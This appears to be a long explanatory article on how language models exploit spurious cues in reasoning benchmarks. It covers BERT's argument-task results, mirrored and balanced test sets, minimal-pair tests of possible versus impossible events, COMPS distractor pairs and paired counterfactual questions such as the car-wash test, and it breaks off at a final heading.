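The strongest single word was "not". Over the whole collection, it had a coverage of 0.64 and a productivity of 0.61. Suppose someone always picks the warrant with "not" when only one has it, and otherwise tosses a coin. The expected score is

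$$\xi_k \pi_k + (1 - \xi_k) \times 0.5 = 0.64 \times 0.61 + 0.36 \times 0.5 = 0.57$$

So "not" alone is worth 57%, seven points above chance. But it is not equally useful in every part of the collection:

| Part of the collection | Coverage of "not" | Productivity of "not" | Score from following "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.66 | 0.65 | 60% |
| Validation | 0.44 | 0.62 | 55% |
| Test | 0.77 | 0.52 | 52% |
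| All | 0.64 | 0.61 | 57% |

BERT scored 71% on the test set from the warrants alone, but "not" predicts the right answer there only 52% of the time. BERT must therefore have combined many weaker cues, and the popular summary of this paper, that BERT was just looking for "not", can't be right. Niven and Kao found other cues, such as "is", "do", "are", "will not" and "cannot", though they searched only for single words and pairs of adjacent words. They also found that "not" played a smaller part in the items BERT found easy than it did for two simpler models, so BERT had apparently learned when to ignore it.

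A list of cues made by hand includes only those a person can name, but a model with hundreds of millions of parameters can use combinations that nobody would think to count. Balancing avoids this problem because it can cancel cues without anyone identifying them.

### Mirroring every item

The test was easy to balance because people had written each wrong warrant to support the opposite of the claim, so negating the claim makes the wrong warrant right. Niven and Kao added a second copy of every item with the claim negated and the answer reversed. In the Google example, the new claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, the reason stays the same, and the right warrant is now that all other search engines redirect to Google. For most items in the validation and test sets, the opposite claim already existed elsewhere in the collection, and a native English speaker wrote the remaining claims.

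On this mirrored set, any rule that reads only the warrants scores exactly 50%. An original item and its copy have the same two warrants, so the rule must choose the same warrant in both, and that warrant is correct in only one of them. If the rule involves chance and picks the first warrant with probability p, its chance of being right is p on one item and 1 − p on the other, so its expected score is still 50%.

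The proof holds for any cue in the warrants, including combinations that nobody has thought of. It also covers rules that use the reason, because the reason is the same in both copies. Only a rule that uses the claim can score anything other than 50%.

Niven and Kao fine-tuned BERT on the original training items and tested it on the mirrored set, with these results:

| What BERT received | Original test, median | Original test, best run | Mirrored test, median | Mirrored test, best run |
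|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 71.2% | 77.0% | 50.5% | 53.3% |
| Warrants only | 67.5% | 71.2% | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4% | 75.0% | 50.0% | 50.2% |
| Claim and warrants | 50.3% | 73.2% | 50.0% | 51.8% |

The warrants-only score had to be 50%, so it is mainly a check on the construction. The measured 50.1% is slightly off, perhaps because a few copies differ slightly in wording from their originals. The first row is the important result, because BERT was given the whole argument there and could have scored up to 100%. Its mean was 50.4%, and its best run reached only 53.3%.

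The mirrored set still leaves some cues intact. For example, a model could pick the warrant with "not" if the claim contains "not", and the other warrant if it doesn't. This rule gets both copies of the Google example right without any knowledge of search engines. The proof doesn't apply to this rule because the rule uses the claim. A score above 50% on the mirrored set would therefore need a further check before anyone could attribute it to reasoning.

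Balanced COPA is another case where balancing removes the cues in the answer options but leaves the word associations between question and answer. It extends COPA's training items by pairing each original with a new premise that makes the wrong option right. One original item asks for the cause of "The stain came out of the shirt", with the options "I bleached the shirt" and "I patched the shirt". Bleaching is the correct answer, but for the added premise, "The shirt did not have a hole anymore", it is patching. No rule that uses only the options can score above 50% on such a pair. But a model that matches associated words would get both right, because "stain" goes with "bleached" and "hole" goes with "patched".

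### The arithmetic of a fall to chance

A simple model of how a system answers helps in reading these scores. Suppose that the system answers a share s of the items by following a cue, and answers the rest some other way with accuracy k. On items where the cue points to the right answer, it gets all of the cue-driven items right and a share k of the others:

$$\text{accuracy where the cue agrees} = s + (1 - s)k$$

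On items where the cue points to the wrong answer, it gets all of the cue-driven items wrong:

$$\text{accuracy where the cue conflicts} = (1 - s)k$$

A balanced set contains equal numbers of both kinds of item, so the overall score is the average of the scores on the two kinds. An ordinary test contains more items where the cue agrees with the correct answer. The table below uses invented systems and assumes that these items make up 80% of the ordinary test.

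| System | s | k | Cue agrees | Cue conflicts | Ordinary test | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses every time | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Follows the cue half the time, otherwise guesses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 65% | 50% |
| Always follows the cue | 1 | – | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Follows the cue sometimes, otherwise skilled | 0.4 | 0.9 | 94% | 54% | 86% | 74% |
| Skilled and ignores the cue | 0 | 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

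The top three systems all score 50% on the balanced set, although one of them is guessing and another never guesses. Reporting the two scores separately distinguishes them. The difference between the two scores is s, and dividing the conflict score by 1 − s gives k.

The ordinary test also makes the two systems look almost equally good. The system that always follows the cue scores 80% and the one that mixes skill with cue-following scores 86%, but on the balanced set they are 24 points apart. A drop after balancing does not by itself show that a system has no skill, so systems should be judged by their scores on the balanced set.

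Niven and Kao report only the overall score on the mirrored set. If BERT still scored its usual 71% on the original half, an overall score of 50.5% would mean it got about 30% of the negated half right. This split is a guess, because they used mirrored validation items to choose which version of each trained model to test, and those versions may have done worse on the original half. Papers that balance a test would be more useful if they reported the score on each half.

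### The same cues after a few examples

A model fine-tuned on a whole training set has many chances to learn that set's peculiarities. Kavumba and colleagues asked in 2022 whether a model that learns from only a few examples avoids this. They turned each inference item into a sentence with a gap between the premise and the hypothesis, which RoBERTa could fill with "yes", "maybe" or "no". RoBERTa was originally trained to predict missing words, so a few examples are enough to teach it the format, and the study used 16 for each label.

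The test used HANS, a balanced set in which every hypothesis reuses words from its premise but only half of the hypotheses follow from it. For instance, "The doctor advised the president" does not follow from "The president advised the doctor". A model that treats shared words as a sign that the hypothesis follows will do well on the half that do follow and badly on the other half.

After training on examples from MNLI, another large inference collection, RoBERTa got 98.7% of the first half right and 7.4% of the second. The average is 53%, which on its own would look like guessing. By the formulas above, s is 0.91, so the cue determined about nine in ten answers. After training on examples from SNLI, the scores were 91.3% and 31.7%, and s is 0.60. The SNLI result is less certain because the second-half scores varied a lot between the three runs.

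A model that answered "yes" to every item would produce the same pattern without using shared words at all. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the tested model got 66.7% of ordinary MNLI items right, twice what it would score by always giving the same answer.

Kavumba and colleagues then scrambled the word order in HANS. After the MNLI examples, accuracy fell only from 98.7% to about 91% on the half where the cue gives the right answer, and stayed below 10% on the other half. Only word order shows who advised whom, and RoBERTa was hardly using it.

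The results on COPA were mixed. For cues in the options alone, RoBERTa showed almost no gap with 8 examples, scoring 79.1% on items with cues and 77.4% on items without. With 100 examples the gap was 4.6 points, which Kavumba and colleagues read as a sign that RoBERTa was starting to use the cues. But with groups of only 190 and 310 items, a gap of up to about seven points could be due to chance. The 2021 study found a gap of 6.6 points after fine-tuning on all 500 original training items. A gap that grows with more examples makes sense, since a model can learn the patterns specific to a test only from that test's examples.

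The result was different for cues that link the premise to the options. Even with 8 examples, RoBERTa scored 83.0% on the items that it could solve with shuffled words and 55.7% on the rest. This is probably because the model learned associations such as the one between "tipped" and "poured" from its original training text, before it saw any examples. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the group "without cues" consists of the items that RoBERTa models mostly failed in the shuffled test, and some of those may just be difficult for RoBERTa. That group also has only about 90 items, so the margin of error around 50% is roughly ten points.

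### What BERT could have learned, and later models

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". For the models they trained, that is a fair reading of a 50% score. It doesn't follow that BERT could not have learned to do the task. They fine-tuned it on the original items, where following the cues paid off, and a model has little reason to learn something harder when the cues already work. (The caption of their results table describes the training set as balanced, but their text says that they trained on the original data.)

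Niven and Kao mention in a footnote that BERT scores above chance when the training set is mirrored as well as the test set. They attribute the improvement to patterns that hold across claims and warrants together, of the kind that the matching rule for "not" would use. They leave the details to a later paper, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement such patterns explain. The task's creators had earlier trained simpler models on a mirrored training set and got chance accuracy on the original test. They suspected that the near-identical items were too difficult for those models.

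In *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested nine models without fine-tuning them. They joined each warrant to its reason and claim and checked which version each model gave the higher probability. BERT-large, the version that Niven and Kao used, scored 47.7% on the original items and 51.7% on the mirrored set. The best model, RoBERTa-large, scored 54.3% and 59.9%. None of the nine did better on the original items than on the mirrored ones. This fits the view that the cues were specific to this collection and that BERT learned them during fine-tuning, not during its original training.

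Some later models did much better after fine-tuning. In *Commonsense Reasoning*, Branco and colleagues used a version of the task with the spurious cues removed, most likely Niven and Kao's mirrored set. Averaged over five runs, RoBERTa-large scored 81.5%, T5-large 74.3% and GPT-2 medium only 54.0%. If this was the mirrored set, a rule that ignores the claim could not score above 50%, so such a rule cannot explain RoBERTa's result, although it fits BERT's original score. RoBERTa may have evaluated the arguments or only learned to match claims with warrants, and Branco and colleagues did not try to separate the two.

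Current language models can do the original task without fine-tuning. Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (*ArgBench*, April 2026) gave several models the original items with instructions and, in some tests, four worked examples. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, scored 0.865 with instructions alone and 0.908 with examples. These are macro F1 scores, which average performance over the two possible answers and should be close to accuracy here. The higher score roughly matches the 90.9% accuracy of trained people.

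Four examples are far too few to teach a model which words mark the right warrants in this collection, so the explanation for BERT's 77% doesn't easily apply here. But the items have been public since 2018, and a model trained on web text may have seen them with their answers, which could explain its score instead. Testing the same models on the mirrored copies would help check for this, since a model that had memorised the original answers would tend to get the negated versions wrong.

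ArgBench also illustrates why a score near chance may not mean that a model lacks the ability being tested. When Ajjour and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to think step by step, its score on the same items dropped from 0.865 to 0.549. This prompt is unlikely to have made the model worse at understanding arguments. Some models had trouble following the instructions in this format, and Qwen3-32B ran out of space before giving an answer on 78% of the argument reasoning items. The benchmark assigned a random answer in those cases, which pulls a score towards chance regardless of the model's ability.

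## Writing sentence pairs in which the associated word is wrong

A model that matches "stain" with "bleached" still gets credit on Balanced COPA, because the associated word is also the right one. Researchers test whether a model relies on such matches by writing conflict items, in which the associated word is wrong.

The sentence "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" is missing its last word. "Medication" is associated with cures and diseases, but a medication can't discover anything. A guest could, though the word "guest" has no association with either. A model that ranks words by association will rank "medication" above "guest", and one that ranks them by what is possible will do the reverse.

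### Building the pairs

A single conflict pair can't show why a model failed, because "guest" may just be a strange word there. The test also needs pairs in which association favours the right word and pairs in which it favours neither word. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) used five endings for each English sentence, enough to make all three kinds of pair.

| Ending | Possible? | Typical? | Related to the rest of the sentence? |
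|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| patient | yes | no | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

Tests of common sense often don't separate typical events, the kind that usually happen, from events that are only possible. Michaelov and colleagues give an example from HellaSwag, a widely used test in which a model picks the next event in a short scene. A woman is trying to wash a dog, and all four continuations could happen, so the right answer is just the most likely one.

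The English sentences come from an experiment on how people read. Each sentence needs a living being in the last position, so a thing in that position makes the event impossible. Linguists call this an animacy violation. There were 154 English pairs for each comparison and 57 Mandarin ones. (The reported scores fit 155 and 58 pairs better, since a model can't get exactly half of 57 pairs right, but the difference is too small to matter.)

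In the Mandarin pairs, the changed word is a verb. A student can solve a maths problem or hang it up, though the second is odd, but can't baffle or restrain it. "Baffle" is the related impossible verb and "restrain" is the unrelated one. The Mandarin set has no counterpart to "patient".

### Scoring them

To score a pair, researchers compare the probabilities of the two whole sentences. The probability of the shared beginning, c, cancels out, which leaves

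$$\log P(\text{guest} \mid c) + \log P(\text{.} \mid c, \text{guest}) - \log P(\text{medication} \mid c) - \log P(\text{.} \mid c, \text{medication})$$

The model gets the pair right if this number is above zero, however small it is.

The sentences need their full stops because "medication" could start a longer phrase, such as "medication research team", which would make the sentence possible. A model that gives such a continuation a high probability gives the full stop a low one, which lowers the score of the "medication" sentence.

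Michaelov and colleagues used only base models because they wanted to study prediction rather than the ability to answer questions.

### Guest against medication

The paper's text mentions 35 models, but its appendix gives scores for 40. Those 40 models range from 135 million to 14 billion parameters and include versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral NeMo. This table summarises their English scores.

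| Possible ending | Other ending | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 99.3% | 95.5% | 100% |
| doctor | guest | 97.9% | 93.5% | 100% |
| doctor | medication | 93.0% | 85.8% | 98.1% |
| doctor | patient | 82.7% | 70.3% | 90.3% |
| patient | stamp | 95.5% | 87.1% | 98.7% |
| patient | medication | 74.8% | 69.0% | 79.4% |
| guest | stamp | 77.7% | 68.4% | 84.5% |
| guest | medication | 32.4% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

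With "guest" and "medication", these models preferred the impossible sentence about two times in three. A test made only of pairs like "doctor" and "stamp" would miss this and suggest that the models almost never confuse possible and impossible events.

With 154 pairs, the margin of error around 50% is about 8 points, so scores between 42.1% and 57.9% are consistent with guessing. On the conflict pairs, 39 of the 40 models score below that range. The exception is a version of BLOOM with 1.7 billion parameters, which scores 42.6%.

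The Mandarin results are similar but less certain. Michaelov and colleagues tested the 25 models whose training included Mandarin. On average, these models preferred "solved" to "restrained" in 92% of pairs and to "baffled" in 81%, but they preferred "hung" to "baffled" in only 34%. With 57 pairs, the margin is 13 points, so the band around 50% runs from 37% to 63%. On the conflict pairs, 20 models are below this band and five are inside it.

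Scores are also low on the comparison of "hung" with "restrained", averaging 55%, and only three models score above the band. So there is little sign that the models recognise an odd but possible event in Mandarin, even without a misleading association. The sentences may be part of the reason. People had rated the plausibility of the English sentences, but the study that supplied the Mandarin ones reports no such ratings.

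### Why the score falls below chance

The four English comparisons without "doctor" show how relatedness and possibility combine. The models average 75% when both endings are related and 78% when neither is. Relatedness gives little help in these cases, so the models must be using something else, probably whether the event is possible. Their average rises to 95.5% when relatedness favours the possible ending and drops to 32.4% when it favours the impossible one.

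A simple sum fits these figures well. The log-odds of an accuracy a are

$$\ln \frac{a}{1-a}$$

which is 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. An accuracy of 95.5% gives 3.05, and 32.4% gives −0.74. Suppose that possibility adds an amount p and relatedness adds or subtracts an amount r. Then p + r = 3.05 and p − r = −0.74, which gives p = 1.16 and r = 1.89. When relatedness favours neither ending, only p remains, and log-odds of 1.16 correspond to an accuracy of 76%. The measured averages are 75% and 78%.

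This description is rough because it treats 40 models and all their sentences as one system. But it suggests that the models are sensitive to what is possible, and about 1.6 times as sensitive to relatedness. A system insensitive to possibility would score about 50% when relatedness is equal and close to zero on the conflict pairs, and these models did better on both.

Michaelov and colleagues also fitted a regression to predict whether a model gets a pair right, using the relatedness, typicality and frequency of the two changed words. The regression estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The relatedness values come from latent semantic analysis, an older method that builds word vectors from counts of how often each word occurs in each document, so they come close to measuring co-occurrence. The typicality values are people's plausibility ratings.

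| Factor | χ² for the possible word | χ² for the impossible word |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | 176 | 198 |
| Typicality | 129 | 127 |
| Frequency | 394 | 303 |

The χ² value measures how much worse the regression fits without the factor, and a value above about 11 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. As expected, models did better when the possible word was more related, more typical or more common, and worse when the same was true of the impossible word.

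Relatedness therefore has an effect that typicality and frequency don't explain. But frequency had the clearest effect of the three, and Michaelov and colleagues call it a possible confound. Some failures on the conflict pairs may occur because the impossible word is more common, so anyone writing new pairs should match the two words for frequency first.

### Larger models and longer training

Larger models were not reliably better on the conflict pairs. Gemma 2 had the two lowest scores, 18.1% with 2 billion parameters and 16.8% with 9 billion. The two older Gemma models scored 40.0% and 41.3%. The three smallest BLOOM models did better than the two largest, but OLMo 2 improved from 34.8% at 7 billion parameters to 39.4% at 13 billion.

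To study size and training more systematically, Michaelov and colleagues turned to Pythia, a family of models whose developers published saved copies from throughout training. They tested ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 points each. These are some of the scores for the largest:

| Training step | doctor or stamp | guest or stamp | guest or medication |
|---|---|---|---|
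| 0 | 43.9% | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| 512 | 42.6% | 44.5% | 41.3% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 51.0% | 36.8% |
| 2,000 | 94.2% | 71.6% | 36.8% |
| 8,000 | 99.4% | 76.8% | 25.2% |
| 143,000 | 100% | 73.5% | 29.0% |

At step 0 the model is untrained and guesses. Its score on the conflict pairs then falls while its score on the easiest pairs rises. So the model must be learning something in this period that helps with "doctor" and hurts with "guest", and relatedness fits that description.

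The other sizes follow the same pattern. All ten scored between 25.2% and 38.1% on the conflict pairs at the end of training. The only score above chance at any point was 50.3%, from the 31-million-parameter version in its first few steps, when its choices were still random.

In the study of symbol grounding, the models relied less on co-occurrence as training went on, but that did not happen here. Michaelov and colleagues warn that the problem may even get worse as developers train on more data. Their results for the largest Pythia model only weakly support this, because almost all of the drop in its score came in the first 8,000 steps. For the remaining 135,000 steps, the score stayed between 25% and 29%.

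### Keeping the words and swapping their roles

The earlier paper *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) reached a much more favourable conclusion. It tested five models, from BERT to MPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on pairs of sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The models gave a higher score to the possible sentence in 93% to 98% of these pairs.

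In other pairs, the swapped sentence was unlikely rather than impossible, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The models scored between 74% and 84% on these pairs. Larger models did better, but even the largest scored below people, whose average ratings favoured the intended sentence in 95% of cases.

People scored 100% on the impossible pairs, partly because Kauf and colleagues excluded participants who did not rate the possible sentences in this group at least one point higher than the impossible ones on a seven-point scale.

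The two studies differ in what their pairs hold constant. One swaps the roles and keeps the words the same, so "teacher" and "laptop" are equally related in both sentences. Its right sentence also describes a typical event. Michaelov and colleagues instead gave the impossible sentence the more related word and made the possible event unusual. The studies agree where they overlap: the closest comparison to the teacher and the laptop is "doctor" against "medication" or "stamp", where the averages were 93% and 99%.

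After swapping, a model could still succeed by learning which nouns usually come before or after each verb, since "bought the laptop" is a common phrase and "bought the teacher" is not. Kauf and colleagues built several simpler systems that help test this. One adds the verb's PMI with its subject to its PMI with its object, counting negative values as zero. It scored 66% on the impossible pairs and no better than chance on the unlikely ones. A more elaborate system, which combines such counts with word vectors, reached 90% on the impossible pairs but was also at chance on the unlikely ones.

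A score of 93% to 98% on the impossible pairs seems less impressive when a system using counts and vectors gets 90%. The lower scores on the unlikely pairs are better evidence that the language models had learned more than which words usually occur with each verb.

Only two of the five models preferred "The principal scolded the child" to the reverse, and only one preferred "The craftsman taught the trainee", although people found both easy. Some other failures are poor evidence about the models. For example, the expected answer in one pair is that the orderly assists the dentist, but people's ratings slightly favoured the reverse.

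### Robins, penguins and wugs

*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) uses minimal pairs to test what models know about the properties of things. In a typical pair, "A robin can fly" is right and "A penguin can fly" is wrong. It has 49,280 pairs covering 521 things and 3,645 properties. The main test used 22 models from before 2022, the largest of which was GPT-J.

The scoring differs from the method above. Misra and colleagues compared only the probability of the property, given the words before it:

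$$\log P(\text{can fly.} \mid \text{A robin}) \quad \text{and} \quad \log P(\text{can fly.} \mid \text{A penguin})$$

The scored words are the same in both sentences, so it doesn't matter whether "robin" or "penguin" is more common. This avoids the frequency problem in the cure sentences, where the changed word is part of the score. The changed word must come before the scored words, so this method would not work for "guest" and "medication".

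Misra and colleagues chose the wrong nouns in four ways. For "has striped patterns", where the right noun is "zebra", they used:

- "horse", the closest relative in a hierarchy of categories
- "deer", which shares the most properties with zebras
- "giraffe", whose word vector is the most similar
- "bat", picked at random

Even the weakest model got 71% of pairs right when the wrong noun was random, but no model scored above 76% when it was similar to the right one. Nouns with similar word vectors were about as misleading as close relatives or animals with shared properties. GPT-J chose correctly against all four wrong nouns in 53% of cases, where guessing would give 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

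These pairs make the association less helpful but don't reverse it. "Giraffe" and "zebra" appear in similar contexts, but "striped" is still more strongly associated with "zebra". A model could therefore get many of the pairs right from association alone. Later versions of the test, which use only animals, address this in two steps.

| Version | Example | What the change rules out | Average accuracy |
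|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A robin can fly. | – | 67.1% |
| Invented word | A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | Repeating a phrase from the training text | 68.9% |
| Distractor before | The penguin sentence comes before the robin sentence. | Relying on the link between "robin" and "fly" | 59.2% |
| Distractor in between | The penguin sentence comes after the robin sentence. | Relying on the link between "robin" and "fly" | 47.2% |

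An invented word such as "wug" has no properties of its own, so the model has to get them from "robin". But "robin" and "fly" are still in the same text, so a model can answer correctly just by linking those two words.

The distractor removes that advantage. The text now introduces two invented words: "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin." The model then has to choose whether a wug or a dax can fly. "Robin" and "penguin" are in the text either way, so their links with "fly" can't determine the choice. The model has to match each invented word to its animal.

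Some correct answers on the invented-word version must come from something other than consistent knowledge about the animals. When a model failed the plain version of a pair, it still got the invented-word version right 41.3% of the time. If a model gives flying a higher probability for penguins than for robins, it should also give it a higher probability for a wug that is a penguin than for a wug that is a robin.

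### Why nearness matters

With the distractor in between, the average was 47.2%, which is not distinguishable from chance, but the models differed widely. The GPT-2 and EleutherAI models, which process text from left to right, did worse the larger they were. GPT-J was 26.2 points below chance, at about 24%, even on pairs where it had answered the plain version correctly. The distractor lowered these models' scores much less when it came first. BERT and similar models, which use the words on both sides of a gap, showed no such pattern.

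GPT-J's scores for one example show the effect growing. The property is "has hooves", the right animal is a horse, and the wrong one is a dog. Higher (less negative) scores mean a higher probability.

| Version | Score with the right subject | Score with the wrong subject | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −3.83 | −4.96 | 1.13 |
| Invented word | −2.15 | −3.39 | 1.24 |
| Distractor before | −2.92 | −2.90 | −0.02 |
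| Distractor in between | −3.62 | −3.09 | −0.52 |

A model would fail in this way if it simply assigned the property to whichever invented word came last. This rule is always right when the robin sentence comes last and always wrong when the penguin sentence does. If Misra and colleagues had used only one order, a model following the rule would have appeared either to master the task or to fail it completely.

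In the cure sentences, a score below chance reflected a preference for the associated word. In the distractor test, association favours neither answer, so GPT-J's below-chance score of 24% is evidence of a shortcut based on position and doesn't measure how strongly the model relies on word pairings.

Misra and colleagues checked two other explanations. "Wug" comes from a well-known experiment on child language, and pictures usually show it as a bird, so a model might already link the word with birds. They replaced the invented words with random ones such as "lepuvu", and the models' choices stayed the same in 80% of pairs. When they changed "is a" to "is a type of", 90% of the choices stayed the same. The overall pattern of results remained in both checks.

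They also tried four sizes of GPT-3, up to 175 billion parameters, on a sample of 1,200 pairs per version. All four scored below chance with the distractor in between. Models that OpenAI had trained further on code and human demonstrations did no better overall. Without a distractor, the largest GPT-3 and these further-trained models all got about 90% of the pairs right.

### Newer models on the same pairs

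*Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald, 2024) returned to the distractor pairs with 12 models of up to 13 billion parameters. Most were newer, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, and four were instruction-tuned. The study used 256 test pairs, each in both orders. Without worked examples, the base models were still at chance on average.

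The models improved steadily when given instructions and up to six worked examples, and came close to their scores on the plain version. Part of the earlier failure may therefore have come from the format. A base model given only two sentences about wugs and daxes has no indication that the text is a reasoning exercise, and examples provide one.

Examples can also introduce a cue. If the right answer is the first invented word in all six, a model could learn to pick the first word. Misra and colleagues checked for this by testing each set of examples on pairs where following the position helps and on pairs where it hurts. With the original sentences, most base models did well on both. They then turned each item into a question, such as "Which one of them has a flat tail?", to be answered with one of the two invented words. On these questions, many base models followed the position in the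 examples, and some scored below chance when it was misleading. Mistral and Gemma 2 stayed well above chance overall.

The four instruction-tuned models scored above chance in both formats when they were given instructions. OLMo's tuned version still favoured the animal mentioned first, even when the right answer in every example was the one mentioned last.

The plain pairs remain difficult too. *XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) translated them into 17 languages and tested an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. In one item about what heats food, the right answer is "toaster". The model scored high only when the wrong noun was random, such as "wren", and did worse with nouns such as "coffee maker" or "kettle".

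### What a sentence probability measures

One objection to all of these tests is that a sentence can be improbable for many reasons besides being false or impossible. People hardly ever write that a guest or a medication discovered a cure, and the training objective doesn't specify which of two such rare sentences should be more probable.

Kauf and colleagues found that a sentence's score depends on much more than its plausibility. They compared the scores of each sentence and its swapped version across many pairs. If plausibility dominated, sentences with high scores would tend to have swapped versions with low scores. People's ratings followed this pattern for the impossible pairs, with a correlation of −0.29. The models' scores were positively correlated, at 0.57 to 0.95, because sentences made of common words scored well in either order. Raw sentence probability is therefore a poor measure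 of plausibility, and researchers should compare scores only within closely matched pairs.

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, asked whether models hold information about possibility that their probabilities don't reveal. They took pairs of sentences describing events that differ in how possible they are, such as baking a cake inside a freezer and baking one inside a sigh. For each sentence, they recorded the model's internal numbers at the final full stop. They subtracted one sentence's numbers from the other's and averaged the differences over many pairs to get a direction that should separate one category of possibility from another. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lies further along that direction.

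They then applied these directions to conflict sentences from the same English experiment that Michaelov and colleagues had used. In one, research is funded by either a traveller or a microscope. Sentence probabilities were "systematically misled", but the internal directions separated the sentences reliably. This held for models with at least 2 billion parameters, including both sizes of Gemma 2, which had the lowest scores on "guest" and "medication". Results for smaller models were mixed.

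A low score on the conflict pairs shows that relatedness can outweigh the distinction between possible and impossible when a model predicts a word, though the model may still have learned the distinction. Lepori and colleagues needed labelled examples to find the directions, and their evidence that the directions affect what a model writes is preliminary. But the probabilities do determine what a base model writes, so the conflict pairs are still a fair test of its predictions, even if they underestimate what it has learned.

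Another limitation is that Michaelov and colleagues tested only animacy violations. Sentence probability seems to be unreliable for other kinds of impossibility too. Lepori and colleagues used Gemma 2 to predict what percentage of people would call an event possible. For "clean a cloud", the estimate was 57% from sentence probability and 9% from internal directions. For staying awake for five years, the estimates were 60% and 25%. In both cases, 5% of people called the event possible. These items don't set an associated word against the right answer, so they can't show whether relatedness is equally misleading for other kinds of impossible event.

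Another objection is that most people use assistants, not base models. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, 2024) found that instruction tuning generally left the sensitivity of sentence probabilities to plausibility unchanged, and sometimes reduced it. In both base and tuned models, these probabilities were a more reliable measure of plausibility than asking the model. But the comparison did not focus on pairs with a misleading associated word, so it can't show whether tuned models would also prefer "medication" to "guest".

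The models in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* have at most 14 billion parameters and date from early 2025 or earlier. Their scores are poor evidence about current chat and reasoning models, which can work through a question before answering.

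## Changing one fact in a familiar question

Chat and reasoning models can answer questions directly, so researchers can test them without comparing sentence probabilities. To find out whether such a model relies on a familiar answer, researchers can use counterfactual items, which change one fact in a familiar question so that the usual answer is wrong.

For example, if a coffee shop is 50 metres away, most people would walk there. If the destination is a car wash and the person wants to wash their car, they need to drive, because the car has to be there. The short distance is still a cue for walking, so this counterfactual item is also a conflict item.

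The car-wash question spread on social media in February 2026. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, by the AI company Opper, found that only 11 models recommended driving when asked once. Only five did so ten times out of ten: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4. GPT-5 got it right seven times out of ten.

Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, wrote 100 short questions of 20 kinds, each with a tempting wrong answer, and tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did best, at 80.3%, while GPT-4o scored 39.7%. The five car-wash questions were among the hardest, averaging 40%. One asks whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres away to have a boat repaired. The models differed widely on these questions. GPT-4o got none right, while Claude Opus 4.6 got 73%. Tang calls the 40% average near chance, but GPT-4o's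 score looks like the result of following the distance rather than guessing. These figures are based on few answers. The text mentions ten runs per question, but the totals are out of 300, which implies three.

### Why each question needs a twin

A model that answers "drive" to the car-wash question may have taken into account that the car must be there, or it may just tend to recommend driving whenever someone asks "walk or drive?" The second explanation is worth checking because Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small, older model, did better on the question than GPT-5.

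The result can be checked with a matching question for which the usual answer is still right. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk there. A model will switch from driving to walking if its answer depends on whether the car is needed, but not if it recommends driving by default.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, wrote 100 such pairs, called CORE-100, in which the two versions differ by a small edit. In one pair, the object is either a couch or a lamp, and only the couch is too heavy to carry. Five people rated each version, and a pair stayed in the set only if the edit reversed the answer people preferred.

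Let $p_A$ be the share of answers that choose the more demanding action, such as driving, when the hidden requirement applies. Let $p_R$ be the share that choose it when the requirement doesn't apply. Li and colleagues call the difference selectivity:

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A perfect model has a selectivity of 1. A model that always recommends driving gets every changed question right, but its selectivity is 1 − 1 = 0. These are the results for five of the ten models and for the human raters:

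| | Demanding action when needed | Demanding action when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models chose the demanding action when it was unnecessary more often than they missed it when it was needed, so a test with only the changed questions would overstate each model's performance. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the changed questions but fourth in selectivity. GPT-5.4 scored 92%, close to the raters' 96%, but chose the demanding action on the twins three times as often as they did. The raters' figures are somewhat inflated because their ratings were also used to select which pairs to keep.

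Attempts to fix the problem also need to be tested on twins. Li and colleagues told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was missing. Its accuracy on the changed questions stayed almost the same, but it chose the demanding action on the twins 31 percentage points more often. Graders can also make mistakes. When GPT-5.4 graded answers to the twins using a note about the hidden requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When it was given only the question and the right answer, it made no mistakes.

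### The car-wash question as competing associations

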